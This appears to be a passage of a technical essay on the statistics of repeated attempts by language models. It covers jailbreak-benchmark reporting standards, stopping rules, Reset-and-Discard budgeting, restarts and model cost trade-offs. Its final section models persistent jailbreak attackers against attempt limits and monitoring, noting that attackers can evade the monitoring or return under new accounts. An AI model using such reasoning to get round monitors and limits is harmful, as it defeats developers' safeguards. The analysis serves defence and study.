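*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and Monteuuis and colleagues both propose reporting standards. Combined with the problems above, they suggest that a report on repeated attempts should state:

- the number of attempts n per problem or request, and whether testing stopped at the first success;
- how the attempts differ, for example in random seed, wording or method, and whether the attacker learns from failures;
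- the temperatures of the model and the grader, and any filter that all attempts share;
- whether a success means one success, success every time, or an average over attempts;
- the grader, its version, and its rates of false positives and missed successes on similar answers;
- for an attack, the result of asking the unchanged request the same number of times.

Reporting the number of successes for each problem also lets other researchers calculate pass@k, pass^k and the effective sample size.

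## 2026: how many attempts are worth making

Every attempt takes money or time, so at some point another one stops being worthwhile. That point depends on whether someone commits to a batch of attempts in advance or checks each result before trying again, and on how well they know p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

### When to stop on a single problem

Suppose a solution is worth $10, an attempt costs $0.20 and p is 10%.

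As shown earlier, the n-th attempt in a batch adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the chance of at least one success. The attempt is worth buying if this gain, multiplied by the value of a solution, exceeds the attempt's cost. The first attempt is worth $1, the 16th about $0.21 and the 17th about $0.19. The 17th is worth less than it costs, so the best batch has 16 attempts.

With a check after each attempt, the buyer can stop at the first success. If the buyer knows p, the next attempt still has a 10% chance of success even after 50 failures, so it is still worth $1. Attempts are therefore either not worth starting or worth repeating until one succeeds, which takes 1/p = 10 attempts on average.

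Usually nobody knows p. If beliefs about it follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the estimate of p after n failures is α/(α + β + n). With α = 1 and β = 9, the estimate starts at 10% and falls to 5% after ten failures and 2% after 40. At 2%, an attempt is worth exactly the $0.20 it costs. More failures can only lower the estimate, so the buyer should stop there.

| Situation | When to stop | Chance of success | Average attempts | Average gain after costs |
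|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, p = 10% | After 16 attempts | 81.5% | 16 | $4.95 |
| One at a time, p = 10% | At the first success | 100% | 10 | $8.00 |
| One at a time, α = 1, β = 9 | At a success or after 40 failures | 81.6% | 15.7 | $5.03 |
| One at a time, α = 0.3, β = 2.7 | At a success or after 12 failures | 41.8% | 8.8 | $2.42 |

The last row also starts from an estimate of 10%, but its distribution includes more problems that are nearly hopeless. Each failure is therefore stronger evidence that the problem is one of them, so the buyer should give up sooner.

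Batches are faster because the attempts can run at the same time. Small batches are a good compromise between saving time and limiting extra attempts. With p = 10% and a check after every four attempts, a success takes an average of 2.9 rounds instead of ten and requires only 1.6 more attempts.

A similar rule works when answers have scores instead of being right or wrong. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as a box that costs money to open. The best policy is to stop once the highest score reaches a threshold, where the average improvement from one more answer equals the cost of getting it. If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and each answer costs 0.005, the threshold is 0.9, which takes ten answers on average to reach.

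The threshold depends on the distribution of scores, which differs between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues' method estimates the threshold from the answers drawn so far and errs on the high side, so it keeps drawing while the estimate is uncertain. On two collections of chatbot prompts, it matched the scores of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer answers. The scores came from reward models, and the method does not correct their mistakes.

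### Dividing a budget among problems

Suppose three problems have success probabilities of 50%, 10% and 0.1% per attempt, and someone has to divide ten attempts among them in advance. If each attempt goes to the problem where it most increases the chance of a solution, the easiest gets four, the middle one six and the hardest none. With 1,000 attempts, the same rule gives 11 to the easiest, 53 to the middle one and 936 to the hardest.

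If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then after k attempts the next one raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)^k, which is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) explains that problems of intermediate difficulty should therefore get the most attempts, and that harder problems should get more only if the budget is large enough. Bae tested four rules that favour harder problems, using stored samples and an average of 16 attempts per problem. On sets that the model mostly solved, the best rule achieved at least half of the possible improvement over equal division. On hard sets it achieved at most 13%, even though it used the true value of p for every problem.

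If a verifier can check each attempt, nobody has to decide in advance how many attempts each problem gets. A common approach, solve-to-completion, repeats a problem until the model solves it and then moves to the next. *More Bang for the Buck* shows that this can work badly when problems vary in difficulty. If the average miss rate falls as a power law with an exponent b below 1, the number of problems solved in t attempts grows only as t^b.

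The reason is that a few hard problems take most of the attempts. The share of problems still unsolved after t attempts each is roughly t^(−b), so the hardest of m problems typically takes about m^(1/b) attempts. That is a large part of the total for all m, so a total of n attempts solves only about n^b problems. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, b was 0.34, so ten times as many attempts solve only 2.2 times as many problems.

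The paper proposes a method called Reset-and-Discard:

1. Try every problem once.
2. Discard the problems that the verifier marks as solved.
3. Try each remaining problem once more, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose that half of 100 problems have a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance. Ten rounds of Reset-and-Discard use about 600 attempts and solve about 50 problems. Solve-to-completion, taking the problems in random order, solves about two with the same number of attempts, because it soon reaches a hard problem that takes 1,000 attempts on average.

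The method works because an attempt is, on average, more likely to succeed on a problem with fewer failed attempts. Switching problems after every attempt is provably at least as good as switching after any larger number of attempts, whatever the distribution of difficulty. With an unlimited supply of problems, every attempt goes to a new one, so the number solved grows in proportion to the budget. In a finite set, this growth stops being proportional once each problem has been tried once. Given enough attempts, both methods solve the same problems.

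The researchers measured the savings on SWE-bench Lite by replaying the DeepSeek model's attempts from Brown and colleagues' data. Solving 10% of 266 issues took 6,448 attempts with solve-to-completion and 182 with Reset-and-Discard. For targets between 5% and 25%, Reset-and-Discard used 17 to 36 times fewer attempts and cost 18 to 38 times less. The savings were much smaller where the model rarely failed. With gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, Reset-and-Discard used at most 2.4 times fewer attempts on HumanEval.

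These figures reflect the weakness of solve-to-completion more than the strength of the new method. A user who already limits every problem to the same number of attempts, and stops when one succeeds, would save much less by switching.

Reset-and-Discard also needs a verifier to decide what to discard. In a simulation on GSM8K, the verifier accepted 8% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of correct ones. With a budget of one attempt per problem, Reset-and-Discard solved 69.2% of the problems, compared with 52.1% for solve-to-completion. With twice that budget, both methods had reached their limit of 94.4%, compared with 99.0% with a perfect verifier. The imperfect verifier lowers the limit because neither method returns to a problem after accepting a wrong answer.

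Bae shows that no method can beat such rounds, on average, without information that distinguishes one problem from another. Past results from a similar model can supply that information. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, rounds solved 14% of the MATH problems with Pythia-1.4B, a small model. Using a larger Pythia model's record on the same problems to choose what to try next raised this to 27%. In a separate set of runs, the gain was 11.1 percentage points with a perfect verifier, but only 0.6 when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. Strong language models' difficulty ratings, based on the problem text, helped little because they poorly predicted which problems the weak model would fail.

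### Restarting a slow attempt

Reset-and-Discard resembles an older method of restarting programs that always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time. Suppose a program finishes in one minute with probability 20% and otherwise takes 100 minutes. Without restarts, it takes 80.2 minutes on average. If the user restarts it with new random choices whenever it hasn't finished after one minute, the average falls to five minutes.

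Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out the general theory of restarting in 1993. If the distribution of running times is known, restarting after a well-chosen fixed time gives the lowest average running time. If it is unknown, a schedule of time limits that starts 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 takes at most a logarithmic factor longer than the best fixed limit. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (2007), Streeter, Golovin and Smith looked for a single schedule to use on a whole set of problems.

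Restarting a series of independent attempts at the same problem does not improve the chance of success, because each attempt is already a fresh start. Reset-and-Discard gains by moving to a different problem. Restarts can help on a single problem if one attempt is a long process that can go wrong early, such as an agent's session. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a monitor predicts when a coding agent's session will fail and stops it, and the agent starts again with access to its earlier edits. This worked better than restarting from nothing, but it means the sessions are no longer independent.

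Restarting can also reduce the chance of success. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) points out that Luby and colleagues' result concerns average running time and does not guarantee more successes within a fixed budget. For example, a program that always needs ten minutes will succeed within a ten-minute budget only if nobody restarts it.

### Many cheap attempts or one expensive one

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). GPT-6 Luna, a model from September, costs $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). If all three use the same number of tokens, one attempt with Astra costs as much as four with Sol or 80 with Luna.

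The table shows the chance of success per attempt that the cheaper model needs to match Astra on a given problem. For batches, matching means having the same chance of success for the same money. For attempts checked one at a time, it means having the same average cost per solution, which is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success, p.

| Astra's chance in one attempt | Sol, batch of 4 | Sol, one at a time | Luna, batch of 80 | Luna, one at a time |
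|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20.5% | 15% | 1.1% | 0.75% |
| 90% | 43.8% | 22.5% | 2.8% | 1.1% |

These thresholds look easy to meet, but they apply to individual problems, and a model's average score cannot show how many problems meet them.

The thresholds also leave out the cost of checking. Suppose an attempt uses 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, and that p is 1% for Luna and 60% for Astra. If checking is free, a solution costs $0.27 from Luna and $0.36 from Astra. If checking each answer takes $1 of a person's time, a solution costs about $100 from Luna and $2 from Astra.

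Sometimes the cheaper model hardly needs extra attempts to match the more expensive one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

*More Bang for the Buck* recommends running a small model on every problem first and sending only the unsolved ones to a larger model. In its HumanEval tests, the small Llama model was the cheapest way to solve the problems within its reach. However, the small model used Reset-and-Discard while the larger ones used solve-to-completion, so the comparison exaggerates the small model's advantage.

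### Limiting and detecting an attacker's attempts

A developer defending a model wants to keep the chance of at least one success low. For small p, that chance is about 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np. Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed therefore has nearly the same effect as allowing a tenth as many attempts.

| | p = 0.1%, limit of 100 | p = 1%, limit of 1,000 |
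|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| p cut tenfold | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| Limit cut tenfold | 1.0% | 63.4% |

The risk falls tenfold only if np is already small. In the Opus 5 coding test, filters made each attempt less likely to succeed, but the attacker still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts. The filters would be far more useful combined with a strict limit on the number of attempts.

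A developer can also try to detect attackers. Suppose monitoring catches each failed attempt with probability d and then ends the series, and that the attacker otherwise continues until one attempt succeeds. Let s be the chance of eventual success. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back at the start:

s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s.

Solving for s gives

s = p / (p + d − pd).

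For p = 1% and d = 5%, this is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. Without detection, an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed.

| Chance of catching a failed attempt | Eventual success, p = 1% | Eventual success, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Even a detector that misses 95% of failed attempts is therefore useful against a persistent attacker. At p = 1% and d = 5%, the series lasts about 17 attempts on average, so adding a limit of 100 attempts would make almost no difference. A limit of ten would reduce the chance of success from 17% to 7.7%.

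The calculation assumes that p and d stay the same across attempts. An attacker who learns from failures or learns to avoid the monitoring will do better than the formula implies. The calculation also assumes that the developer acts at once. If suspension is delayed, each attempt made in the meantime is another chance to succeed.

The formula's most important assumption is that a suspended attacker cannot return under a new account. If each account gives an independent 17% chance of success, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once with four accounts, and an 84% chance with ten. Detection then protects the model only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get or the developer can recognise a returning attacker.

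Stricter detection also affects ordinary users. If monitoring wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and a single flag closes an account, a user who makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of losing access. Requiring several flags before closing an account would protect these users but also give attackers more attempts.
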